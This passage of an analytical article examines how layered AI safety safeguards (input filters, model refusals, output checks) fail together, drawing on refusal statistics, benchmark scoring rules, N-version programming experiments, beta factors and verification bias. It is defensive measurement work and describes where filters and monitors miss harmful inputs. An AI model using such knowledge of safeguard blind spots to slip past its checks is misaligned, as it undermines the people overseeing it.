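(10/59 × 32.9%) + (49/59 × 11.0%) = 14.7%

The change in mix alone would have lowered the refusal rate by 12.1 points, from 26.8% to 14.7%. Higher refusal rates within the two test sets added 5.6 points, so the observed rate was 20.3%, a fall of 6.5 points.

The size of each part depends on whether the rates within the test sets or the mix is changed first. Changing the rates first gives a gain of 13.3 points from the rates and a loss of 19.7 points from the mix. The rates give a gain and the mix gives a loss in either order.

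Even the gain within the test sets is a selection effect. The 10 AdvBench prompts and 49 XSTest prompts that got past Jev both happened to include a larger share of prompts that the model refuses than their full sets did. If each prompt were its own group, the model's reply to it would be the same in both columns, and the change in mix would account for the entire fall.

Economists have the same difficulty when they split the wage gap between two groups of workers into a part that comes from differences in education, experience and occupation, and a remainder. The remainder may reflect discrimination or unrecorded differences between the groups. Similarly, if a chatbot generated new replies to the requests that passed its filter, a gain within each category of request could mean that the model had improved, or only that the remaining requests in that category were easier for it.

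Few prompts got past the filter, so the higher refusal rates within each test set may be due to chance. If Jev had let through 10 AdvBench prompts at random, the model would have refused five or more of them about one time in five. If it had let through 49 XSTest prompts at random, the model would have refused seven or more slightly over one time in four. The change in the mix of prompts is much less likely to be due to chance, because Jev let through XSTest prompts at about 13 times the rate of AdvBench prompts.

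### What counts as a refusal

These rates also depend on the refusal labels, which a program assigned by looking for set phrases. One of the researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found that, of the three refusals by the model recorded on the 250 harmless prompts, one was actually an answer. The check didn't include any of the 193 recorded refusals of harmful prompts.

Of the 40 answers to harmful prompts, 6 (15%) were safe. If the same share held for all 527 answers, about 79 would be safe. The model alone would then have responded safely to about 38% of the harmful prompts, although it refused only 27%.

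Behind the tiered filter, the model answered 47 harmful prompts. If 15% of those answers were safe, its rate of safe responses behind the filter would be about 32%, still lower than without the filter. If 22% were safe, the rate would not have fallen. The true share could easily be that high, since 42 of the 47 answers were to XSTest prompts, some of which have innocent readings. For example, Jev gave the model's answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?" a harm score of only 0.01. The refusal rate on the combined test sets fell, but it is much less certain that the rate of safe responses did.

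### The results for the whole system

The model's refusal rate is lower behind both versions of the filter than it is without one. Both versions nevertheless remove most of the harmful answers, and they do so at different costs to harmless requests:

| Arrangement | Model's refusal rate on harmful prompts it receives | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.8% | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
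| Single filter | 22.7% | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filter | 20.3% | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The single filter lets fewer harmful prompts through but refuses more harmless ones, so these figures don't show which design is better. Cognetti and Krishnamachari therefore raised the single filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765, where it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered filter. At that threshold, it let 4.6% of harmful prompts through, compared with 5.6% for the tiered filter. After they tuned the tiered filter as well, it let 3.9% through.

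This small advantage may not carry over to new prompts. When the researchers chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%, both designs let through 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, well over the 10% limit the researchers had set when choosing the thresholds. After tuning, the tiered filter no longer checked any answers, so it had become a single filter.

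Checking the answers also causes wrong refusals. At the original tiered settings, the check withheld answers to 7 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones. Without it, the system would have let 47 harmful prompts through instead of 40, but it would have refused 4 harmless prompts instead of 10.

The percentages for harmful prompts also depend on the sizes of the test sets. The tiered filter let through 0.6% of AdvBench prompts and 18.5% of harmful XSTest prompts. It let through 5.6% overall because AdvBench supplied 520 of the 720 prompts. The overall figure would be 9.5% if the two sets had equal weight. Neither weighting is based on what people send to chatbots.

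### Requests that the filter has already stopped

Anyone who tests a model behind a filter has to decide how to score the requests the filter blocks. The tiered filter blocked 661 of 720 harmful prompts, and the model refused 12 of the remaining 59. The success rate is 93.5% if blocks count as successes, 1.7% if they count as failures, and 20.3% if they are left out. All three rates come from the same stored replies. On the full set of prompts, including those the filter blocked, the model refuses 26.8%. The 93.5% rate reasonably describes the filter and the model together, but it would be badly misleading as a description of the model alone.

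*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests AI agents on office tasks such as approving payments and sharing customer records. It pairs each suspicious task, in which company records show that the agent should not do what it was asked, with a legitimate task that has the same business goal. The model vendor's safety filter ended 10 of 13,500 runs. All 10 were on suspicious tasks, and Zhao and Lin scored them as safe stops. A block on a legitimate task would have counted as a failure to complete it. They scored blocks this way because, they reasoned, a company using these models would get the same behaviour.

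Because so few runs were blocked, leaving them out changed no model's safety rate by more than about 0.1 percentage points and left the ranking the same. Reporting safety and completed work separately made a much bigger difference. GPT 6 Astra avoided harm in 99.1% of suspicious runs and Gemini 4 in 98.2%, but GPT 6 Astra completed only 84.2% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 94.2% for Gemini 4. When a pair of tasks counted as a success only if the agent handled both correctly, Gemini 4 succeeded on 92.6% of pairs and GPT 6 Astra on 83.3%.

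The scoring rule matters much more when a filter blocks many of the test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, whose filter either refused flagged prompts or sent them to a weaker model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when it counted the weaker model's answers and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. These tests measure ability rather than safety, but safety tests have the same problem of how to score blocked inputs.

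Leaving out blocked inputs can make a model look better than counting them as failures or letting weaker models help with them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with weaker models helping on 23 of the 267 tasks, and 79.03% if those 23 count as failures. The difference implies that 16 of the 23 were solved. Dropping all 23 would raise the score to 86.5%, but that score would cover only the 244 tasks the filter left alone, so it couldn't fairly be compared with another model's score on all 267.

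## Why separately built layers fail on the same inputs

A developer who wants two safeguards to miss different inputs might have two teams build them without contact. Software engineers have used this idea, called N-version programming, for decades. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The hope of very high reliability depended on the versions failing independently, but theory and experiment in the 1980s showed that keeping the teams apart doesn't achieve this.

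### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given task. Building a version independently means drawing a program at random from this population. The *difficulty* of an input *x*, θ(*x*), is the share of these programs that would fail on it. For safeguards, θ(*x*) is the chance that the input defeats a safeguard of a given kind.

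A version drawn at random fails on the input *x* with probability θ(*x*), so its average failure rate is E[θ], where E is again the average over all inputs. Now draw a second version without regard to the first. On any given input the two fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging this over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is the average squared distance between an input's difficulty and the mean difficulty. Multiplying out that square and averaging gives E[θ²] − E[θ]², which rearranges to the equation above. In that equation, E[θ]² is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, independently built versions will on average fail together more often than that product.

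If 800 of 1,000 harmful inputs have difficulty 0 and the other 200 have difficulty 0.5, a filter drawn from the population misses 100 of them on average, or 10%, and so does a later layer drawn from the same population. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 10 inputs missed by both. But all the inputs that the filter misses have difficulty 0.5, so the later layer misses half of them on average, and 50 get through. The difference of 40 per 1,000 equals the variance of difficulty, 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04.

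The two layers are independent on any one input. If an input is known to have difficulty 0.5, seeing the filter miss it doesn't change the later layer's chance of missing it. But if the difficulty is unknown, the filter's miss shows that the input is hard, which raises the later layer's chance of missing it from 10% to 50%. A third layer of the same kind would also stop only half of what reached it, leaving 25 inputs, while multiplying the layers' overall miss rates would give 1.

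A filter of the same kind as the later layer passes an input with probability θ, and the later layer stops that input with probability 1 − θ, so the covariance in the formula given earlier is −Var(θ). Such a filter should therefore lower the later layer's success rate, or at best leave it unchanged.

The effect can be large even if no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs have difficulty zero and the rest have difficulties between 1% and 10%. A single version fails on 0.02% of inputs. Their figures imply that two versions both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as many as if they failed independently. They also calculate that a majority vote would need 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

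These results are averages over many possible pairs, so two particular versions may have no failures in common. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from such a pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in a row. An input's difficulty, θ, is also hard to measure, because estimating it would take many independently developed programs, which a new project doesn't have (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001).

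### Building the layers by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulties, θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The same steps as before give

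chance that both fail = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance has replaced the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Two versions can then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose that for each method, 200 of the thousand inputs are hard, with difficulty 0.5, and the rest have difficulty 0. Each layer still misses 100 inputs on average. An input can get past both layers only if it is hard for both methods, and such an input gets past both a quarter of the time.

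| Inputs hard for both methods | Inputs both layers miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | +0.040 |
| 100 | 25 | +0.015 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 |

The first row is Eckhardt and Lee's case, in which each input is equally difficult for both methods. Independence requires an overlap of exactly 40 inputs, and keeping the teams apart does nothing to produce that number.

Using different methods does give the weaker guarantee that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for a pair built entirely by method A and a pair built entirely by method B. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so averaging it over all inputs shows that E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A developer who can't tell which method is better therefore does no worse, on average, by using both.

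A developer who knows which of two methods is better may catch more inputs by using it for both layers than by using one of each. Suppose method A misses 10% of inputs, method B misses 30%, and every input is equally difficult for each method. Then both layers miss 1% of inputs if they both use A, 3% if one uses A and the other uses B, and 9% if they both use B.

Mixing methods doesn't guarantee zero or negative covariance. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) leave open whether developers can make their methods different enough to produce negative dependence. Even if developers could, they would be unlikely to know for certain that a particular pair of versions had it.

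Diversity can also get in the way of other precautions. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Contact between teams can spread errors as well as correct them. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to cover developments that are not isolated from each other.

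### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known test of independence a year after Eckhardt and Lee's model. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students write the same program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed mistakes the programs had in common.

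Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when the published failure counts imply about 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

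Some pairs' failures overlapped far more than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected overlap of less than one input. If version 20 were a filter that passed on only the 936 inputs it got wrong, version 8's success rate would fall from 99.97% to 65%. If version 8 were the filter instead, version 20 would fail on every input that reached it, so adding version 20 would achieve nothing.

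Programs with the same mistake could still fail mostly on different inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. This error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Programs also sometimes failed on the same input even though their faults were in unrelated parts of the code.

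About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because some parts of any problem are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing is itself a filter that makes the surviving faults more alike.

Redundancy still helped on average. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

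### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that students had written small programs as a class project, without a strict development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

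In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They argued that the critics' counts of identical faults had little bearing on independence, because programs can fail together through different faults. They added that the six-program study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict, and that its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

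Their argument about independence is the stronger one. A stricter process might well have produced fewer faults, but that wouldn't make the remaining failures independent. In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were identical. Identical faults were a much smaller share of those found before acceptance, although five faults are too few to show a trend. Stronger evidence came from a NASA project with 20 programs, in which a team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

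The critics were right that small student programs can't show how well N-version programming works in industry. Knight and Leveson had said themselves that their result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that reliability estimates may be too optimistic when they assume that versions fail independently, not that the method doesn't work.

### The same task given to AI coding agents

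AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and another million random inputs. They replaced the students with AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test code. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, attempted the program in Python, Rust and Pascal with each model. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

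| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but their failures still coincided 3.7 times as often as independence predicts. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Identical failures were only somewhat less common in pairs from different agent systems (55%) than in pairs from the same system (65%). Pairs in different programming languages also had identical failures 55% of the time.

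Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

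Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average before voting would be about 173, so much of the benefit comes from outvoting that program. A vote can't correct the shared geometric mistake when two of the three programs make it.

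A single specification could give an unusual result, so it helps to test many. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Among programs that passed basic tests, a majority vote of five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

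The single-model groups were still correct more often than the mixed groups, 94% of the time compared with 91%. Low dependence is therefore not enough to make a group reliable. Similarly, two layers built by the same good method can outperform a mixed pair.

### Shared difficulty and shared causes

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that two layers fail independently on any given input. A shared cause of failure breaks that assumption. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of missing any harmful input it can translate. Because this difficulty is the same for every input, the model predicts that the layers' failures are independent overall. But both layers depend on one translation service, which fails at random on 2% of inputs, and neither layer can stop an input it can't translate. Out of 1,000 harmful inputs, 20 get past both layers because the service fails. Each layer misses 10% of the other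 980, so about 10 of those get past both, for a total of about 30. Each layer alone misses about 118 of the 1,000, so multiplying their miss rates predicts only about 14.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event or flaw makes several components fail. It also happens in redundant hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

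The right fix depends on whether the layers share a component or just find the same inputs hard. If they rely on the same translation service, another layer that uses it can't stop any input the service has failed on. A developer can instead add a second service or block anything the first one can't translate. If the inputs are hard for every layer, another layer of the same kind will still stop some of them, but a layer whose method handles hard inputs better is the more effective fix.

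In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lists several sources of shared error between AI models that build software and those that check it. The models may share training data, a base model or tools. Buying them from different vendors removes only some of these links, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the first and 10% of the second, the two fail together three times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs can avoid these shared errors for the kinds of flaw they cover. They can't correct a wrong specification, since a program that follows it will pass every check against it.

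Shared difficulty and shared causes can be hard to tell apart. If the specification contains an error, every program that follows it fails on the affected inputs, so those inputs have a difficulty of 1 within that population. The same inputs might be easy for programs that follow a corrected specification. The AI agents' mistake about circles could likewise reflect difficult geometry, overlapping training data or both, and the number of coincident failures alone isn't enough to tell which.

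### The beta factor

Engineers often know too little to estimate difficulties or list every shared cause, so they correct the multiplied failure rates with a single number. The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced the *beta factor*, β, in 1975. It is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable its backups. If two similar layers each miss a share *q* of harmful inputs, then approximately

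joint miss rate = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If each layer misses 1% of harmful inputs and β is 10%, both layers miss 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. Out of 100,000 harmful inputs, 108 get past both layers, instead of the 10 expected from multiplying the two miss rates. The later layer catches about 89% of the harmful inputs that the filter passes, compared with 99% of all harmful inputs.

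When both layers have low miss rates, shared causes account for most of the inputs that both miss. Reducing each layer's miss rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would reduce the product of the two rates a hundredfold, but in this example it reduces the joint miss rate only about elevenfold. Beyond that point, a developer gains more by reducing β than by improving either layer alone.

Engineers can estimate β from the share of recorded failures that had a common cause. Such failures are rare, so the estimates are rough. Four common-cause failures among 40 would suggest a β of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%. Many analysts therefore pool records from different plants or use a generic value such as 10%. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist that awards points for physical separation, diversity and similar precautions, and converts the total into a β,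 typically between 0.5% and 10%. Critics object that these methods rely on evidence from systems that may not resemble the one being assessed.

A second criticism is that a single β implies that every shared cause disables all the components at once. Under that assumption, a third or fourth layer gives no protection against shared causes, even though some of them might affect only two layers. Later methods, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate numbers for failures that affect two, three or more components. The basic formula also assumes that the components have the same failure rate, which fits poorly when a filter and a later layer work differently. It also cannot represent negative dependence.

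β values from hardware may be much too low for AI safeguards. In Yang's study, the misses shared by the two equally accurate AI judges correspond to a β of about 46%.

### Dependence levels for human error

Human checkers need a different correction, because one person's error can make another's more likely. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst first estimates *N*, the chance that the second person would fail if the two were independent. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails given that the first has failed.

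The table applies these formulas to two reviewers who would each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful inputs. The second reviewer sees only the 100 inputs that the first missed.

| Dependence | Chance the second reviewer fails | With *N* = 10% | Inputs both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 55 |
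| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

One way to read the formulas is that the second reviewer sometimes repeats the first one's error and otherwise works independently. The chance of repeating it is 1 in 20 at low dependence, 1 in 7 at moderate and 1 in 2 at high. At high dependence, the second reviewer succeeds on 90% of all inputs but only 45% of those the first reviewer missed.

The analyst chooses a level of dependence based on how closely the two tasks are linked. Dependence is likely to be higher if the same person does both tasks, the tasks happen close together in time and place, or the second person relies on the same information as the first. Similar training and high stress can also raise it. A later US method, SPAR-H, put some of these factors into a table so that analysts with the same facts would be more likely to choose the same level.

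The main weakness is that the levels and their formulas rest largely on expert judgement. Small differences in that judgement can greatly change the estimated chance of failure when the second person is very reliable. If *N* is 0.1%, assuming low rather than zero dependence raises the estimate to 5.1%, about 50 times as high. The levels also leave out negative dependence, as when a second reviewer with a different specialty is especially good at catching what the first one misses.

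The formulas also don't show why the failure rate is higher. The second reviewer may be getting harder inputs, or may be checking less carefully because someone else has already looked. Giving the second reviewer more time might lead to more careful checking but do little to help with harder inputs.

### Allowing for doubt about independence

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a nuclear-style protection system with two software channels, either of which can shut the plant down. The system fails only if both channels fail, just as a harmful input must get past both a filter and a later layer. Its engineers put the channels' failure rates at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 and multiplied these to claim 1 in a million for the system. They believed both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had shown that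 the pessimism about the channels outweighed the optimism about independence.

Their alternative is to ask an assessor for the probability that the channels fail together more often than independence predicts. If that doubt turns out to be justified, they assume the worst case, in which the other channel fails every time the better one does. The system then fails as often as the better channel would alone. Suppose each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the assessor's doubt is 10%. Before any testing of the whole system, the cautious estimate of its failure rate is

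(90% × 1 in a million) + (10% × 1 in 1,000) = about 1 in 10,000

Almost all of this comes from the doubt. If the system then handles 2,000 test demands without failing, the estimated chance of failure falls to about 1 in 48,000, still far higher than the 1 in a million that independence would give.

Testing the whole system avoids having to assume independence, but it becomes impractical for very low failure rates. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

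Evidence about how the developers built the channels can reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate how many tests are needed for two channels that fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% confident that the channels don't tend to fail together needs 43,667 tests without a failure to support a claimed combined failure rate of 1 in a million. At 99% confidence, the number falls to 1,055, but the assessor must have good reasons for that confidence.

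## Estimating the later layer's rate from incomplete records

When a filter blocks requests before they reach the model, a company's records can show only the later layer's conditional success rate. In the thousand-request example with the filter that is strong on plain requests, that rate was 61%. A benchmark of the model without the filter gives only the marginal rate, 86%. Using 86% for requests that pass the filter would greatly underestimate the number of harmful answers, and judging the model by 61% would make it look nearly three times as error-prone as it is.

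Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

The operator can combine the two figures only if the benchmark has the same mix of requests as the real traffic. The records show that 62 requests get past both layers, and the benchmark shows that the later layer misses 140 in all, so the filter must have blocked the other 78. If half of the benchmark's requests were disguised instead of a fifth, the later layer would score 72.5%, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the filter had blocked 213 requests that the later layer would miss.

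### Running every layer on the same inputs

A more reliable method is to give every layer the same labelled inputs and record every verdict, even on inputs that an earlier layer would have blocked. Yang did this with 560 dangerous actions, showing each safeguard only the action itself. A company could do it by running the model on blocked requests in the background and discarding the replies. For the thousand harmful requests, the results would be:

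| | Later layer stops | Later layer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops | 762 | 78 | 840 |
| Filter misses | 98 | 62 | 160 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The second row gives the conditional success rate, 98 of 160, and the bottom row gives the marginal rate, 860 of 1,000. In normal operation, the later layer receives only the inputs counted in the second row.

The test inputs must not depend on what either layer can catch. If testers collected them from requests that the filter had flagged, the second row would be empty. Inputs already used to repair one layer cause a milder version of this problem. The team that built the rules had used one of Yang's three collections this way. When a case exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the case.

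For a two-by-two table like this one, statisticians usually write the correlation between the layers' misses as φ (phi). It is the same quantity as the ρ in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where the layers agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

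φ = (62 × 762 − 98 × 78) / √(160 × 840 × 140 × 860) = 0.31

Because the filter misses 160 requests and the later layer only 140, φ can't reach 1 here. The largest possible overlap is 140, and φ would then be 0.92. In general, if *p* is the smaller miss rate and *q* the larger,

largest possible φ = √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)))

The maximum possible φ can be very low when the two layers' miss rates are far apart. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the later layer misses 30%, φ can't exceed about 0.15. At that maximum, the later layer stops none of the harmful requests that get past the filter, yet a reader who saw only the correlation would think the two layers were nearly independent.

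Dividing φ by its ceiling makes different pairs easier to compare. In the example this gives 0.34, which is also the 39.6 joint misses beyond what independence predicts divided by the 117.6 extra joint misses that complete overlap would produce. *On Association Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables* (Warrens, 2008) showed that φ, Cohen's kappa (a common measure of agreement) and several related measures become the same coefficient when each is divided by its ceiling.

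### When reviewers check only some of the cases

Live traffic is unlabeled, so people must judge which requests were harmful, and they usually check the ones a safeguard has flagged. Similarly, doctors offer a biopsy to patients with an abnormal scan and send most of the others home. A study that counts only the biopsied patients will overstate the scan's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects. This is called *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had this bias without their authors recognizing it.

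Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a way to correct this figure by assuming that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied people with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The scan's estimated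 sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The assumption fails if doctors also use other information to choose whom to biopsy. If they biopsied people with normal scans only when they could feel a lump, one in eight would be too high a rate for those who weren't biopsied, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. Reviewers who read a chatbot's answers only after a user complains would likewise overestimate how often the unread answers are harmful, because answers that draw complaints are more often harmful.

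Verification bias also affects the later layer's rate and can hide the filter's effect. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, studied breast cancer screening in which women get an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. They chose rates close to those of real tests. Out of 1,000 cancers, mammography misses 310. MRI by itself would detect 86% of the 1,000, but it detects only 220 of those 310, or 71%. Both tests miss the other 90. If only a tenth of these 90 are discovered, the researchers will count 220 detections among 229 known cancers and report a success rate of 96%.

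So the rate the researchers observe behind the first test is above the marginal rate of 86%, although the true rate there is well below it. Similarly, if a chatbot company's reviewers found only 6 of the 62 harmful answers, the later layer would seem to stop 98 of 104 harmful requests, or 94%. Undiscovered misses can be common even in careful studies. In one screening trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both tests and the usual year of follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers, and the researchers found them only because they had planned a longer follow-up.

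The usual remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged inputs. The content-checking system in *PinSieve* (2026) passes low-risk items automatically and audits some of them, each with a known probability. It weights each audited item by one divided by that probability. For example, if reviewers read one in 50 of a chatbot's answers, each harmful answer they find counts as 50.

A random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky revealed moderation failures that a sample of labelled posts could not show. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers read 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful or sensitive and agreed that 84% were unsafe. They also read 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network and judged 27 unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled only 6, or 22%. All 6 had labels of a kind that Bluesky mostly applies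 automatically. The random sample contained no unsafe posts caught by the labels that people apply, probably because moderators mainly look at reported posts.

Confirmed user reports can set a maximum for the later layer's success rate without giving an estimate of it. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the harmful items a platform removes after confirmed reports are a minimum count of what its automated system missed, whatever people's reasons for reporting. In the thousand-request example, the later layer stopped 98 harmful requests. Suppose users also report 20 harmful answers and reviewers confirm them. The layer then missed at least 20, so its conditional success rate is at most 83%. Further confirmed reports can only lower this maximum. If reviewers confirmed some reports by mistake, the company has to reduce the 20 accordingly.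 The method gives no minimum for the rate, because harmful answers may go unreported.

### Estimating how many requests both layers miss

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate the number of cases that nobody has found. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first group was probably about a fifth of the population.

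A company could treat its two layers as the two catches. Suppose it runs both on all live requests, and reviewers confirm which of the flagged requests were harmful. The company would then know three cells of the table: 762 requests that both layers stop, 78 that only the filter stops and 98 that only the later layer stops. Capture-recapture estimates the fourth cell as

requests both miss = (78 × 98) / 762 = about 10

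The true number is 62. The estimate is too low because capture-recapture assumes that the layers are independent. The filter stops 762 of the 860 requests that the later layer stops, or 89%, so the method assumes that the filter also stops 89% of the requests that the later layer misses. The filter stopped 78 of those, which would put the total at about 88 and leave 10 that both layers miss. But the filter stops only 56% of the later layer's misses, because most of them are disguised requests.

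When two detectors tend to catch the same cases, their large overlap makes it look as if they missed few. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture as a way to count a platform's wrongful removals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to bring an appeal, so audits and appeals tend to find the same errors.

Capture-recapture also can't show whether the layers are independent, because it assumes they are when it fills in the missing cell. The completed table therefore always has a φ of zero. A company whose filter blocks requests before they reach the later layer can't use the method, because it has no overlap to count.

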